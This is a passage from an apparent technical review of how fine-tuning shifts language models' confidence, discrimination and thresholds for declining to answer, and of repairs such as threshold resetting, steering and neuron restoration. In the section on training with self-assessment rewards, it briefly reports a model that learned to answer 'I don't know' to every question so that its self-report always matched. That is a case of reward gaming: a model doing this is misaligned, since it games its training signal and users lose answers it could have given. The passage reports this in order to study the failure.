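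The near-even split between 112 and 104 results partly from how the researchers counted. Some of the 12 scores rise with confidence, while others, such as token entropy, rise with uncertainty. The researchers didn't reverse the second kind, so a useful entropy score has a negative PRR. For BART on SQuAD, the PRR of answer probability rose by 0.626 and that of token entropy fell by 0.638. They counted the first change as an improvement and the second as a decline, although both mean that the model's confidence ranked its answers better.

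In all 18 combinations of task and model, one of the two scores improves and the other declines, so together they add 18 improvements and 18 declines to the total regardless of what SFT did. The ranking by answer probability alone improved in 13 of the 18 combinations, including all six on SQuAD. Four of the five declines were on math.

Some of the models weren't really attempting the task before SFT, so their confidence at that point may have meant little. The study therefore also compared the model after one pass through the training data with the final model. PRR fell in 110 of 216 combinations, but only two of the changes were significant. This is weak evidence that further SFT affects the ranking once a model has learned the task.

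### A study in which the ranking improved

In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) trained three copies of Qwen3-4B-Instruct on the same examples: one with SFT; one with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers; and one with preference training, which pushes a model towards one reply and away from another. They tested each copy on seven sets of questions, including TriviaQA and GSM8K. For multiple-choice and other classification tasks, they measured confidence as the probability of the chosen label relative to the other labels. For the rest, they asked the model whether its answer was correct and compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No".

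| Training | Accuracy | Mean AUROC | Average gap between confidence and accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.2% | 0.806 | 0.163 |
| SFT | 82.0% | 0.879 | 0.034 |
| Reinforcement learning | 80.6% | 0.809 | 0.135 |
| Preference training | 81.3% | 0.785 | 0.117 |

On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the copy trained with reinforcement learning had an average confidence of 97% on its least confident tenth of answers, and 60% of those answers were right. After supervised fine-tuning (SFT), average confidence on the least confident tenth was 61%, and 58% of those answers were right.

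Xie and colleagues attribute the difference to the methods' training objectives. SFT's loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often each answer occurs in the data. Reinforcement learning keeps raising the probability of any answer that gets slightly more reward than the others, until the model is nearly certain of it. This argument addresses calibration but doesn't explain why SFT raised the AUROC, because pushing confidence values towards 0 or 1 needn't change their order.

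The experiment also does not show that reinforcement learning created the overconfidence. The original model had already gone through reinforcement learning and was already overconfident, and both of the other methods narrowed the gap somewhat. The preference training was also unusual because, for math and trivia, the rejected reply was an empty string. That teaches a model to prefer any answer to none, which may help explain why the AUROC on math fell from 0.773 to 0.629.

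A further experiment by Xie and colleagues shows that confidence levels and ranking can change separately. The model looked up documents for TriviaQA questions whenever its confidence was below a cutoff. With a cutoff of 0.1, the original model looked up 25.0% of the questions and the SFT version 1.6%. With a cutoff of 0.9, the original looked up 30.6% and the SFT version 83.5%. The AUROC on these questions was 0.829 for the original and 0.908 for the SFT version. If a company withheld answers below a cutoff of 0.1 and kept that cutoff after such training, its system would almost never withhold an answer, even though the model had become better at flagging its errors.

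### Why the two studies differ

Much of the disagreement comes from how *Confident in a Confidence Score* counts its results, since answer probability mostly improved in that study too. The remaining differences could have several causes.

Xie and colleagues included examples of judging answers as right or wrong in their training data, then tested the models on the same kind of judgment. The mean AUROC rose by 0.088 on the three tasks that used this judgment and by 0.062 on the four classification tasks. The other study used ready-made scores and did not train the models to judge their answers.

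The two studies conflict most clearly on math. AUROC rose to 0.897 in Xie and colleagues' study, but answer probability became a worse guide to correctness for four of the six models in the other study. Xie and colleagues trained the model on its own correct solutions. When they used the solutions supplied with GSM8K instead, accuracy fell from 92.5% to 83.1%. Training on unfamiliar solutions can therefore make answers less accurate, and a confidence score may change as a result.

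The two studies also started from different models. Reinforcement learning had pushed the confidence of Xie and colleagues' model to extremes, so SFT had obvious room to improve it, whereas BART had not been trained with reinforcement learning. A company that fine-tunes a chat assistant on its own contracts starts from a model like Xie and colleagues' but, as in the BART study, trains it without any examples of self-evaluation, so neither result predicts what will happen to its model.

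### Estimates of discrimination and threshold

In an exploratory analysis from March 2026, Cacioli compared Llama-3-8B-Base with the instruction-tuned version on TriviaQA. The discrimination index d_a was nearly the same, at 1.45 and 1.39, while the criterion moved by 0.48 towards confidence. Cacioli concluded that instruction tuning mainly changes how a model responds and has little effect on its ability to discriminate.

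The AUROCs from the same data suggest the opposite, at 0.836 for the base model and 0.773 for the tuned one. Bell curves with a d_a of 1.39 would give an AUROC of about 0.84, so the fitted curves describe the tuned model poorly. In Cacioli's corrected July analysis, the two AUROCs were nearly equal, which supports the view that discrimination barely changed. However, the criterion came from grouped answer probabilities, not from decisions to decline, and the comparison covers everything between the base model and the finished assistant, not just SFT.

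*Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models* (Cacioli, 2026) came closest to the missing study by estimating d' and meta-d' before and after SFT. Llama-3-8B-Instruct was trained on 651 examples meant to make it more confident when it answered science questions correctly, then tested on 3,000 trivia questions in four subject areas. On science questions, estimated d' rose from 0.46 to 0.60 and estimated meta-d' fell from 0.66 to 0.54, and the study found no reliable improvement.

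The estimates were too uncertain to rule out a change. In science, the difference in meta-d' between this model and one trained on all subjects was −0.04, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.46 to 0.42. Cacioli also tested whether meta-d' stayed within 0.17 of its original value in the other three subjects, and could not confirm this for any of them.

A bigger problem is that the study forced open-ended answers into the two-choice format that Cacioli later dropped. The resulting d' therefore describes answer probability, not declining to answer, and the study did not measure the answering threshold.

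Storing the same model's weights at lower precision changed its M-ratio on arts questions from 1.54 to 0.61, while its AUROC rose only from 0.68 to 0.71. A tester should therefore run both checkpoints at the same precision.

The training doubled the gap between the average log-probabilities of right and wrong science answers, from 0.076 to 0.152. The larger gap does not by itself show better discrimination, because the two distributions would overlap as much as before if the spread of the values also doubled.

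### What happens at each training stage

Developers usually follow SFT with preference training and often with reinforcement learning. Comparing a base model with a finished assistant mixes the effects of all these stages. Checkpoints from each stage are public for OLMo, Tulu 3 and SmolLM3, so researchers can separate the effects in those models.

Moon compared the SFT and preference-trained checkpoints of OLMo 2, OLMo 3, Tulu 3 and SmolLM3 on 500 multiple-choice questions. Preference training raised confidence relative to accuracy in all four model families, by an average of 9.3 percentage points (95% CI 8.4 to 10.1), while accuracy hardly changed. After Moon rescaled each checkpoint's confidence with a fitted temperature, AUROC differed between the two stages by no more than 0.016. Preference training therefore made the models more confident but had little effect on how well their confidence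 ranked correct answers above incorrect ones.

More confidence in multiple-choice options didn't lead to worse decisions about when to decline. On open-ended questions, under a scoring rule that rewarded declining when unsure, all four model families scored higher after preference training. A rise in the probability a model assigns to its answers is therefore poor evidence that it has become less likely to decline.

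Moon's main comparison starts with the SFT checkpoints, so it can't show what SFT did. Moon also cites a 2026 study by Huang and colleagues in which confident errors increased over Tulu 3's training stages, but higher confidence alone could explain that increase. Laubrock provides the best stage-by-stage evidence on SFT alone. In that study, SFT made OLMo 2 worse at recognizing AI-written summaries but much better at judging negated statements, so the direction of the effect can depend on the task even within one model.

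The published checkpoints would allow the missing comparison, between a base model and its SFT version.

### The evidence side by side

The comparison should include Shi and colleagues' probes of internal states and the work of Gekhman, Kaplan and their colleagues on facts that models forget, both discussed in earlier sections.

| Study | Training | Measurement | Explanation it supports | What it can't exclude |
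|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues | SFT on made-up contracts | Declining of unanswerable questions, plots of internal states | Lost discrimination | A threshold so high that the model never declines |
| Li and colleagues | Sufficiency judgments, then HotpotQA | Declining when a passage lacks the answer, recognition score | Moved threshold or disconnected readout | Lost discrimination in ordinary replies |
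| *Confident in a Confidence Score* | SFT on translation, reading and math | Ranking by 12 confidence scores | Changed discrimination or a changed signal | Changes in the answers themselves |
| Xie and colleagues | SFT on seven tasks, with self-evaluation | Ranking and calibration | Improved discrimination | An effect of practice in self-evaluation |
| Moon | Preference training after SFT | Confidence and ranking on multiple-choice questions | Higher confidence with the same ranking | Any effect of SFT itself |
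| Cacioli, March 2026 | All instruction tuning of Llama-3-8B | d_a and criterion from answer probability | Moved threshold | Effects of later stages and of grouping the data |
| Cacioli, April 2026 | SFT to raise confidence in correct answers | d' and meta-d' from answer probability | None clearly | A sizable loss or gain |
| Dong and colleagues | Imitation of copies with a shifted threshold | Discrimination and criterion for tool calls | Moved threshold | Different effects from ordinary SFT |
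| Shi and colleagues | SFT on HotpotQA | Probes of internal states | Disconnected readout | Probes that detect odd questions |
| Laubrock | Post-training of six base models | d', criterion and probes for AI authorship | Changed readout, with some loss inside the model | Different effects on questions of knowledge |
| Gekhman and colleagues, Kaplan and colleagues | SFT on new facts | Accuracy on facts the model already knew | Changed knowledge | A moved threshold as well |

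## Choosing a repair, and resetting the threshold

No published study includes every measurement needed for a diagnosis, but a company testing its own model can take them all. The most useful are d' for the model's decisions to decline, the AUROC of a graded signal such as answer probability, the AUROC of a probe, and accuracy on facts the original model knew. Each fault changes a different combination of these.

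| Diagnosis | Decision d' | AUROC of graded signal | Probe AUROC | Accuracy on facts known before | First repair to try |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold moved | Same | Same | Same | Same | Reset the threshold |
| Readout damaged | Lower | Same or lower | Same | Same | Decide by a signal that still works, such as the probe |
| Representation lost | Lower | Lower | Lower | Same | Return to an earlier checkpoint, or retrain |
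| Knowledge lost | Same | Same | Same | Lower | Restore the facts, or give the model documents to consult |
| Mixture | Lower, with fewer false alarms | Lower | Same or lower | Same or lower | Repair knowledge and discrimination first, and set the threshold last |

"Same" means the change passed an equivalence test with a margin chosen in advance. The knowledge row applies only when each checkpoint has its own labels, because d' would appear to fall with the old labels. If the model never declines, its d' is undefined and the diagnosis must use the other columns.

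When the readout is damaged, the company can often change the model's behavior without training. If answer probability still separates right answers from wrong ones, a program can withhold the improbable answers. If only the probe still works, the program can use the probe's score instead. Retraining the readout on a narrow set of examples is riskier. Laubrock added news judgments to one model's training data, which improved its answers on newspaper articles and textbook summaries but made them worse than chance on chat messages.

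Fitting a curve to the model's decisions to decline can also help distinguish a moved threshold from a damaged readout. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) models the probability of declining as a logistic (S-shaped) function of the model's confidence, holding question difficulty constant. The fit gives a threshold and a "policy temperature", which describes how gradually the model goes from declining to answering as its confidence rises. The curve will shift sideways if SFT has moved only the threshold, and flatten if the decisions have come to depend less on confidence.

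### What a new threshold can recover

Model A declines 35% of unknown questions and 4% of known ones. Moving its threshold 0.91 standard deviations to the left restores the original model's rates of 70% and 20%, so resetting the threshold fully repairs the model.

Model B also declines 35% of unknown questions, but its d' is only 0.46. If the company resets its threshold so that it declines 70% of them, z(F) is 0.524 − 0.456 = 0.068, so it also declines about 53% of known questions. Out of 1,000 questions, it then answers 386 instead of 725, and the share of answers that is correct rises only from 55% to 61%. Model A with its threshold reset answers 550, and 73% of those answers are correct.

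When fine-tuning has both reduced discrimination and shifted the threshold, resetting the threshold recovers part of the loss. Suppose another fine-tuned model declines 20% of unknown questions and 6% of known ones, which gives a d' of 0.71. Moving the threshold to return its false-alarm rate to 20% raises its hit rate to 45%. The remaining 25 points, up to the original 70%, would have to come from better discrimination.

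### Why rescaling confidence doesn't help

Temperature scaling is a common way to correct overconfidence. It rescales the confidence in the answers without changing the answers, unlike sampling temperature, which does change them. For a signal with two options, such as P(True), temperature scaling divides the log-odds by a number T. With T = 2, a confidence of 0.90 becomes 0.75 and one of 0.60 becomes 0.55.

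A rescaling that preserves the order of the confidence values leaves the AUROC unchanged, because the AUROC depends only on that order. A program can withhold the same sets of answers with or without the rescaling by adjusting its cutoff. The rescaling would not reduce the overlap between Model B's curves.

Multiple-choice questions are a partial exception, because temperature scaling preserves the order of the options within a question but not always the order of confidence across questions. Suppose a model gives 73% to one option and 27% to the other on a two-option question. On a four-option question, it gives 75% to its top option and splits the rest equally among the other three. With T = 2, its confidence in the two top options becomes 62% and 50%, so their order reverses. The AUROC can then change slightly, although the scaling adds no information about the model's errors.

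Rescaling still helps in choosing a threshold. If answers with a confidence of 0.75 are right 75% of the time, a company can compare that confidence directly with the costs of errors.

### Choosing the threshold from costs

Suppose a right answer gains 1 point, a wrong one loses L points and declining scores 0. If the model is right with probability p, the expected score for answering is p − (1 − p)L. This is above zero when p is greater than L/(1 + L). Calling that value t, the rule is to answer when p > t, where

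L = t/(1 − t)

The scoring rule that Moon put in prompts, which gives t points for declining, leads to the same decisions.

With t = 0.75, a right answer gains one point and a wrong answer loses three. On average, answering with an 80% chance of being right gains 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points, while answering with a 70% chance loses 0.2 points.

For curves of equal width, these costs also give the best criterion:

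c = −[ln(t/(1 − t)) + ln(N_u/N_k)] / d'

N_u and N_k are the numbers of unknown and known questions. With 500 of each and t = 0.75, the best c is −0.80 for model A and −2.41 for model B. The table assumes that the models answer known questions correctly and unknown ones incorrectly.

| | Unknown declined | Known declined | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A after fine-tuning | 35% | 4% | −495 |
| Model A, original threshold | 70% | 20% | −50 |
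| Model A, best threshold | 93% | 55% | 123 |
| Model B after fine-tuning | 35% | 20% | −575 |
| Model B, set to 70% hits | 70% | 53% | −214 |
| Model B, best threshold | 99.6% | 98.5% | 1 |

Under this scoring, even the original threshold does worse than declining every question, which would score 0. A company that restores the old behavior may therefore restore a bad threshold. Model B discriminates so poorly that its best policy is to decline almost every question.

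The best threshold also depends on how often users ask unknown questions. If 100 of 1,000 questions are unknown, the best c for model A is 0.80. The model then scores 674 points at that threshold, 669 at its fine-tuned c of 1.07, and 630 at its original threshold, so restoring the original threshold after fine-tuning would lose 39 points.

### Changing the prompt

Changing the prompt takes almost no work and mostly affects the threshold. In Gupta and Tanwisuth's tests of safety refusals, the type of system prompt explained 29% of the variation in c not explained by other factors, but only 8% of that variation in d'. More specific instructions about when to refuse made models refuse more often without reliably improving their discrimination.

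The size of the change is hard to control. When the prompt named "I abstain" as a reply, Moon's models declined nearly every question, and changing the stated t made little difference. Without that line, the models often declined a question at one value of t and answered it at a stricter one, which could not happen if they compared t with a fixed estimate of their chances. This inconsistency affected 13.5% of questions on average, and 40% for the final version of OLMo 3 7B.

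Moon also told the models the probability that their answer was right, then asked whether they would give it or decline. On Moon's measure, a model that followed the rule exactly would score 1 and one that ignored the threshold t would score 0. The average score was 0.037. A company should therefore choose a prompt by measuring hits and false alarms under several wordings, rather than rely on a number in the prompt to act as a threshold.

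### Raising the score of "I don't know"

A program with access to the model's raw token scores can add a constant to the score of "I don't know". In the earlier example, this reply had a probability of 0.002 on unknown questions and 0.0001 on known ones. Adding 6.2 to its log-odds multiplies the odds by about 500, which raises the probabilities to 50% and 5%. The constant makes the existing difference visible in the replies, but it would not have separated two equal probabilities.

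Dong and colleagues tested such a constant on decisions about whether to act. They chose its sign and size from 50 labeled examples per benchmark, and it did as well as steering the model's internal states in 19 of 20 combinations of model and benchmark. The labels mattered because some models were already too ready to act. When they steered every model towards acting, balanced accuracy fell in 12 of 25 combinations.

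Those tests used fixed replies such as "Yes" and "No". In ordinary text, a model can decline in many ways, and adding a constant to the score of the first word of "I don't know" also favors answers that begin with "I". *Refusal Tokens* (2024) avoids this by training the model to begin each reply with a special marker for either refusing or responding. A program can then put a cutoff on the probability of the refusal marker or add a constant to its score. The method requires training examples of refusal, and the marker doesn't guarantee that a refusal will follow.

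### A cut outside the model

The most controllable method is to let the model answer every question and have a separate program withhold some of the answers. Moon tested this on 500 questions with the same 12 checkpoints as in the prompt experiments:

1. Tell the model never to decline, and record its answer.
2. In a new chat, ask whether the answer is correct and read P(True).
3. Convert P(True) into a probability of being right, using labeled questions. Moon fitted a step function that never falls as P(True) rises, a method called isotonic regression.
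4. Give the answer only if that probability is above t.

Since the probability doesn't depend on t, raising t can only withhold more answers, so coverage never rises with t. Neither Moon's prompts nor the later training runs guaranteed this, and a good score still isn't guaranteed.

| t | Share answered, "I abstain" line | Share answered, outside cut | Accuracy of answers, "I abstain" line | Accuracy of answers, outside cut |
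|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7% | 46% | 82% | 71% |
| 0.75 | 9% | 17% | 84% | 82% |
| 0.9 | 8% | 4% | 81% | 89% |

A right answer scored 1 point and declining scored t points. At t = 0.5, the outside cut scored 0.067 points per question more than the prompt line (95% CI 0.049 to 0.082). Moon attributes this mainly to the model answering more questions under the outside cut, because P(True) was not clearly better for selecting which questions to answer. At t = 0.75, the difference was only 0.004, and its confidence interval included zero.

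For these results, Moon fitted the conversion on labels from the same two question sets as the test, TriviaQA and PopQA. PopQA's questions range from obscure subjects to popular ones. When Moon fitted the conversion on TriviaQA alone and applied it to PopQA, the cut at t = 0.75 scored 0.071 points per question below the "I abstain" line (95% CI 0.033 to 0.091), and also below declining everything. It let through 29% of the answers, and judging from the scores, only about 52% of those were right. With the conversion fitted on PopQA and applied to TriviaQA, the cut declined too many questions but still scored 0.104 points above the line at t = 0.5.

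The conversion preserves the order of P(True), so changing the question set moved the cut without changing how P(True) ranked the answers. New labels from the right kind of question can correct the cut. In a separate test on OLMo 3 at t = 0.75, a cut based on 100 labels scored worse than declining everything, while one based on 200 scored better. The company should therefore label a few hundred questions from its own users, and repeat this when their questions change. The method also requires a second query for every answer, including those it withholds.

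Some companies would rather limit the error rate than assign a penalty to each error. For this, Phillips and colleagues chose the loosest cutoff that kept the error rate among answered questions below a target on a calibration set. For Ministral 8B on biomedical questions, cutoffs based on how widely the model spread its probability missed strict targets by a wide margin on new questions, because some wrong answers looked as certain as the right ones. Adding a probe trained to predict correctness brought the error rate much closer to the target, but combining the probe with semantic entropy didn't reliably help on the hardest medical questions. They also warn that a high AUROC doesn't guarantee that a strict cutoff will work, so the tester should measure the error rate at the cutoff the company will use.

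### Training on examples of declining

Training builds the new threshold into the model, so the company doesn't need a special prompt or an extra query. But training requires labeled examples, and the model may learn something other than a threshold. When Shi and colleagues retrained their model, for example, it declined about two thirds of the questions it should have answered.

Moon tried to train OLMo 3 7B to follow any stated t. The training set had 2,276 trivia questions, each in four versions: no rule, an instruction never to decline, t = 0.5, and t = 0.9. For the versions that stated t, the target was an answer if the converted P(True) was above t and "I don't know" otherwise. Moon later trained another copy on t = 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. The table compares the share of questions each model answered with the share answered under the outside cut that supplied the training targets.

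| t | Trained on two values | Trained on four values | Outside cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 17% | 64% | 68% |
| 0.5 | 31% | 27% | 36% |
| 0.6 | 4% | 19% | 27% |
| 0.75 | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| 0.9 | 0% | 0.1% | 1% |

The model trained on two values of t answered fewer questions at t = 0.3 than at t = 0.5, although a lower t should make it answer more. At t = 0.75, which it hadn't seen in training, it did no better than declining everything. At t = 0.9, the training target was an answer for only 3.3% of the questions, so the model may have learned little more there than to decline.

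Training on four values of t worked better. The model answered less often as t rose, and it did better than declining every question at 0.4 and 0.6, two values not used in training. It still failed a test Moon had fixed beforehand, which required its decisions at each unseen value of t to match the outside cut for that value better than the cuts for neighboring trained values. They never did. This was a single training run with 50% more examples than the earlier ones. Asking for a short reply also made this model answer 93% of questions at t = 0.75, a similar effect to the one seen in the models trained on two values.

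The trained model had also learned little about its own knowledge. It chose which questions to answer no better than a method based on how often other models got each question right, so it may only have learned which questions are hard. A copy of Qwen2.5-7B with the same training did better. At t = 0.75 it scored higher than it would have by declining every question, and its own labels worked better than another model's. That result comes from one run on 500 questions.

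Training a model to state its confidence can also fail. Moon tried this on OLMo 3, and two of the three resulting models gave a confidence of 29% for about 99% of answers. Their average confidence was closer to their accuracy than before, but their stated confidence varied too little for any threshold to be useful.

Dong and colleagues had more success with the narrower goal of shifting the threshold. They trained each model to imitate a copy of itself with a shifted threshold, and the shift carried over to all 23 combinations of model and outside benchmark that they scored. On the benchmarks where they could measure AUROC, it stayed within 0.02 of its original value. When they trained on correct answers instead, both discrimination and the threshold changed, so a team that wants to change only the threshold should avoid that kind of training.

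### Steering the internal states

Steering moves the threshold without retraining, but it requires access to the model's internal states, and steering too strongly can damage discrimination. Dong and colleagues considered only steering strengths that kept d' within 25% of its original value, which partly explains why d' changed little in their steered models.

*FearCaut-Qwen* (Zhou, 2026) steered a vision-language model as it judged photographs of 65 buildings after earthquakes. Before steering, the model flagged 10 of the 37 unsafe buildings and none of the other 28. Zhou computed a direction associated with fear from emotional photographs that showed no damaged buildings, then added it to the model's internal states. With steering, the model flagged 28 of the 37 unsafe buildings and 10 of the other 28. Its threshold, c, fell from 1.35 to −0.16, meaning it flagged buildings more readily,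 and its discrimination, d′, fell from 1.52 to 1.03.

The fall in d' is uncertain because the model had no false alarms before steering. If its true false-alarm rate had been 5%, it would still have had none among 28 buildings about 24% of the time, and its true d' before steering would have been about 1.03. There is better evidence that steering changed more than the threshold. The model described each building before judging it, and steering only the description produced 94% of the increase in flagged unsafe buildings. The steered and original descriptions gave the same construction type for only 27 of the 65 buildings.

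Zhou also lowered the cutoff on the original model's probabilities until it flagged 38 buildings, as many as the steered model. This gave a d' of 0.53, which corresponds to 25 of the 38 being unsafe. Zhou concludes that steering preserves discrimination better than lowering the cutoff does, but steering flagged only three more unsafe buildings.

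## Restoring discrimination, and checking that it was restored

Resetting model B's threshold leaves its two curves overlapping as much as before. To separate them again, the company has to change the model's weights, and the right change depends on the damage. If only the readout is broken, repairing the weights that turn the internal states into a reply may be enough. If the internal states themselves separate the questions poorly, the model needs training on its own successes and failures. If the model has lost facts, the best-tested remedies are applied during fine-tuning, so to use them the company has to fine-tune the original model again.

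### Putting neurons back

Shi and colleagues, whose probes suggested that SFT damages only the readout, designed a repair for that case. It requires the original model's weights. A neuron here is one row of a weight matrix, and the method returns some neurons to their values from before SFT:

1. Collect 128 examples of when to answer and when to reply "I don't know", and 128 examples of the fine-tuning task.
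2. Score each neuron on both sets. The score is the average squared gradient, which measures how strongly the model's error reacts to small changes in that neuron's weights.
3. Rank the neurons by s_h × log(s_h/s_t), where s_h is the honesty score and s_t the task score, and keep the top half in each layer.
4. Measure how far SFT moved the kept neurons in each layer, relative to their original size, and select the 40% of layers where they moved most.
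5. Return the kept neurons in those layers to their original values. This changes about 20% of the model's weights.
6. Adjust the restored neurons so that each layer's output on the honesty examples stays close to the original model's. Without this compensation, the restored neurons would no longer fit the fine-tuned ones around them.

Neurons rank higher if they matter for honesty but not for the task. A neuron with an honesty score of 4 and a task score of 1 gets 4 × log 4, or 5.5, while one that scores 4 on both gets zero.

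On an 8-billion-parameter Llama fine-tuned on HotpotQA, the repair took about 4 minutes, compared with 9 to 43 minutes for three methods that retrained the model on 5,000 to 9,000 examples. The compensation contributed about as much as the choice of neurons. Across five test sets, the hit rate exceeded the false-alarm rate by an average of 31.1 points before the repair and 42.6 points after the full repair. The gap was 36.3 points with randomly chosen neurons and 33.1 without compensation. With random neurons and no compensation, it was 23.0 points, lower than before the repair.

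### How much of the gain was discrimination

Shi and colleagues report that their method recovers 33.25% of the lost honesty. But they measure honesty by F1 and by the gap D between the hit and false-alarm rates, and both depend on the threshold. On a test with equal numbers of questions to decline and to answer, the underlying rates are:

H = F1 × (1 − D) / (2 × (1 − F1))

F = H − D

Three of the five test sets come from UnknownBench (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023, *Examining LLMs' Uncertainty Expression Towards Questions Outside Parametric Knowledge*). Each is split equally or nearly equally between answerable and unanswerable questions. NEC has 2,078 questions about invented things and 2,072 about real ones. FalseQA has 4,730 questions, half of them with false premises. RefuNQ pairs 3,000 ordinary questions with altered copies in which an invented word replaces a noun.

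The values below were calculated from the published scores for the HotpotQA model. They are approximate because Shi and colleagues averaged each score over three runs.

| Test set | Stage | H | F | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FalseQA | After SFT | 50% | 26% | 0.62 | 0.32 |
| | After repair | 89% | 71% | 0.66 | −0.89 |
| RefuNQ | After SFT | 20% | 3% | 1.07 | 1.38 |
| | After repair | 79% | 41% | 1.03 | −0.28 |
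| NEC | After SFT | 24% | 10% | 0.57 | 1.00 |
| | After repair | 82% | 46% | 1.01 | −0.41 |

On FalseQA and RefuNQ, the repair shifted the threshold substantially but barely changed discrimination. Adding a constant to the score of "I don't know" might have had the same effect. d' rose clearly only on NEC. The pattern is the same for a copy fine-tuned on medical questions, where d' stays at 0.79 on FalseQA, goes from 1.04 to 1.07 on RefuNQ, and rises from 0.72 to 1.05 on NEC.

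Even the NEC gain depends on assuming that the two curves are equally wide. If the curve for invented things were 0.73 times as wide as the curve for real ones, a threshold shift alone would produce both pairs of NEC rates for the HotpotQA model. Some of Cacioli's measurements of answer probability gave ratios about that low. A graded signal would settle the question, but the published scores don't include one.

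Without scores for the original model, it also remains unknown whether there was any lost discrimination to restore on FalseQA or RefuNQ.

Preference training on 5,000 examples restored discrimination at least as well by this calculation, with a d' of 0.77 on FalseQA, 1.10 on RefuNQ and 1.01 on NEC. But it lowered accuracy on HotpotQA from 30.7% to 29.0%, while neuron restoration kept it at 30.3%. The case for restoring neurons is therefore that it takes few resources and lowers task accuracy less.

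### Mixing "I don't know" examples into fine-tuning

A company could try to prevent the damage by adding some "I don't know" examples to the SFT data, a method known as rehearsal. Shi and colleagues tried this with HotpotQA. F1 on FalseQA was 67.1, compared with 56.5 for the model trained without such examples, but a model that declines everything gets 66.7 on a balanced test. The model trained with rehearsal declined about 99% of the false-premise questions and 97% of the answerable ones, a gap of only 2.3 points between the hit and false-alarm rates.

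On RefuNQ, the rates work out to 94% and 87%, giving a d' of 0.42, against 1.07 without rehearsal. Testing only unanswerable questions would have made prevention look nearly perfect. This result comes from one mixture on one model, and a smaller share of "I don't know" examples might do better.

### Training on the model's own successes and failures

Park and colleagues set out to improve discrimination directly. Their training uses the same pairs of questions as their test, a trivia question and a separate "Do you know the answer?" The two replies together earn a reward:

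| | Claims to know | Claims not to know |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 2 | 1 |
| Wrong answer | 0 | 1 |

This reward amounts to one point for a right answer and one for a claim that matches the result. When Park and colleagues rewarded only the match, the model learned to reply "I don't know" to every trivia question and then claim ignorance, which always matches. A lower learning rate avoided the collapse, but accuracy still fell by 7 points. Rewarding only right answers raised d' only from 0.20 to 0.24.

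The reward depends on two separate conversations, whereas ordinary gradient training adjusts the weights for one reply at a time. Park and colleagues therefore used an evolution strategy, which needs no gradients. In each of 750 rounds, it makes 32 copies of the model, adds different random noise to the weights of each copy, and tests every copy on 256 question pairs. It then updates the weights θ:

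θ_new = θ + α × (1/N) × Σ Rᵢεᵢ

Here εᵢ is the noise in copy i, Rᵢ is that copy's reward relative to the average, N is the number of copies and α sets the step size. The update moves the weights towards noise that produced above-average reward and away from noise that produced below-average reward.

In the published figures, the d' of Qwen2.5 3B rose from 0.29 to 1.02 after training. Before training, the model claimed ignorance on 85% of the questions it got wrong (hits) and 77% of those it got right (false alarms). Afterwards the rates were 69% and 29%. The threshold c also moved, from −0.87 to 0.03, but that shift alone can't explain why false alarms fell so much further than hits.

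Accuracy rose from 35.7% to 51.2%, so the set of known questions had also changed. The untrained 3B model had scored below the 1.5B one, which suggests that it was failing some questions for reasons other than lack of knowledge. In the 1.5B model, accuracy hardly changed while d' rose from 0.20 to 0.93, so greater accuracy isn't needed to explain the gain. Models with a higher initial d' gained less: it rose from 0.64 to 0.94 for Qwen2.5 7B and from 0.90 to 0.95 for the 14B model.

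The comparison with other training methods includes calibration tuning, from *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know* (Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues, 2024), which trains a model on graded examples of its own answers to predict whether each one is right. The model in the SFT row similarly learned to reply "Yes" or "No" according to whether it had just answered correctly. PPO and GRPO are common forms of reinforcement learning.

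| Training | d', 1.5B | Accuracy, 1.5B | d', 3B | Accuracy, 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 42.9% | 0.29 | 35.7% |
| SFT on own results | 0.40 | 38.8% | not tested | not tested |
| Calibration tuning | 0.43 | 41.8% | 0.41 | 37.0% |
| PPO | 0.31 | 42.9% | 0.38 | 35.2% |
| GRPO | 0.70 | 42.8% | 0.87 | 35.0% |
| Evolution strategy | 0.93 | 41.9% | 1.02 | 51.2% |

GRPO came fairly close, though it needed more than four times the computing time. Calibration tuning, which is designed to reduce the gap between confidence and accuracy, cut the 1.5B model's average gap from 80 points to 8 but improved discrimination much less.

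*R-Tuning* trains a model to express uncertainty about questions it got wrong. On this test, it lowered the d' of a 1.5B base model from 0.44 to −0.24 and halved its accuracy, even though the model did very well on the measure that *R-Tuning* was designed for. Part of the fall may come from the test format, since *R-Tuning* doesn't train a model to say in a separate conversation whether it knows an answer.

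### Ruling out shortcuts

A model can get better at predicting its errors without using its own knowledge. It might have learned how to handle one prompt, or which trivia topics usually produce errors. Park and colleagues therefore tested the trained models in several other settings without further training.

When a single prompt let the 3B model either answer or reply "I don't know", its choice matched its ability to answer correctly on 78% of questions, up from 60%. On three other question sets, its d' rose from 0.27 to 1.17, 0.34 to 0.84, and 0.19 to 0.60. After training in English only, the 1.5B model's d' also rose in Chinese, Korean and Spanish, but by only 0.14 to 0.21. On school science questions, which require some reasoning, d' rose by 0.14 for the 1.5B and 3B models and by 0.34 for the 7B model.

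Another control comes closest to repairing a fine-tuned model. Park and colleagues first used SFT to teach the 1.5B model half of a set of questions about fictional events. Accuracy on the set reached 52%, with a d' of 0.20. They then ran the evolution strategy on ordinary trivia, and d' on the fictional questions rose to 0.65 while accuracy stayed at 51%. PPO and GRPO erased nearly all of the new facts. This is the most encouraging result for a company that has fine-tuned a model on its own contracts, because the repair needed no questions about the new material and did not erase it.

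Park and colleagues chose fictional events so that the model couldn't judge by familiar names. But if the questions it got right were mostly the ones it had trained on, it could have judged by recognizing the questions themselves.

Question difficulty is a harder shortcut to rule out. A model is likely to get questions about obscure subjects wrong in any prompt, question set or language, so one that learned only to spot obscure subjects would pass most of these controls. Kapoor and colleagues found that models could learn to predict other models' errors as well as their own, and one of Moon's trained models may have learned only which questions are hard. A tester can check for this by scoring the repaired model's replies against another model's right and wrong answers. If d' is just as high, the training has probably taught the model to recognize hard questions. That ability is still useful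 to a company, but it won't reveal gaps specific to the company's own model.

### Whether trained confidence carries over

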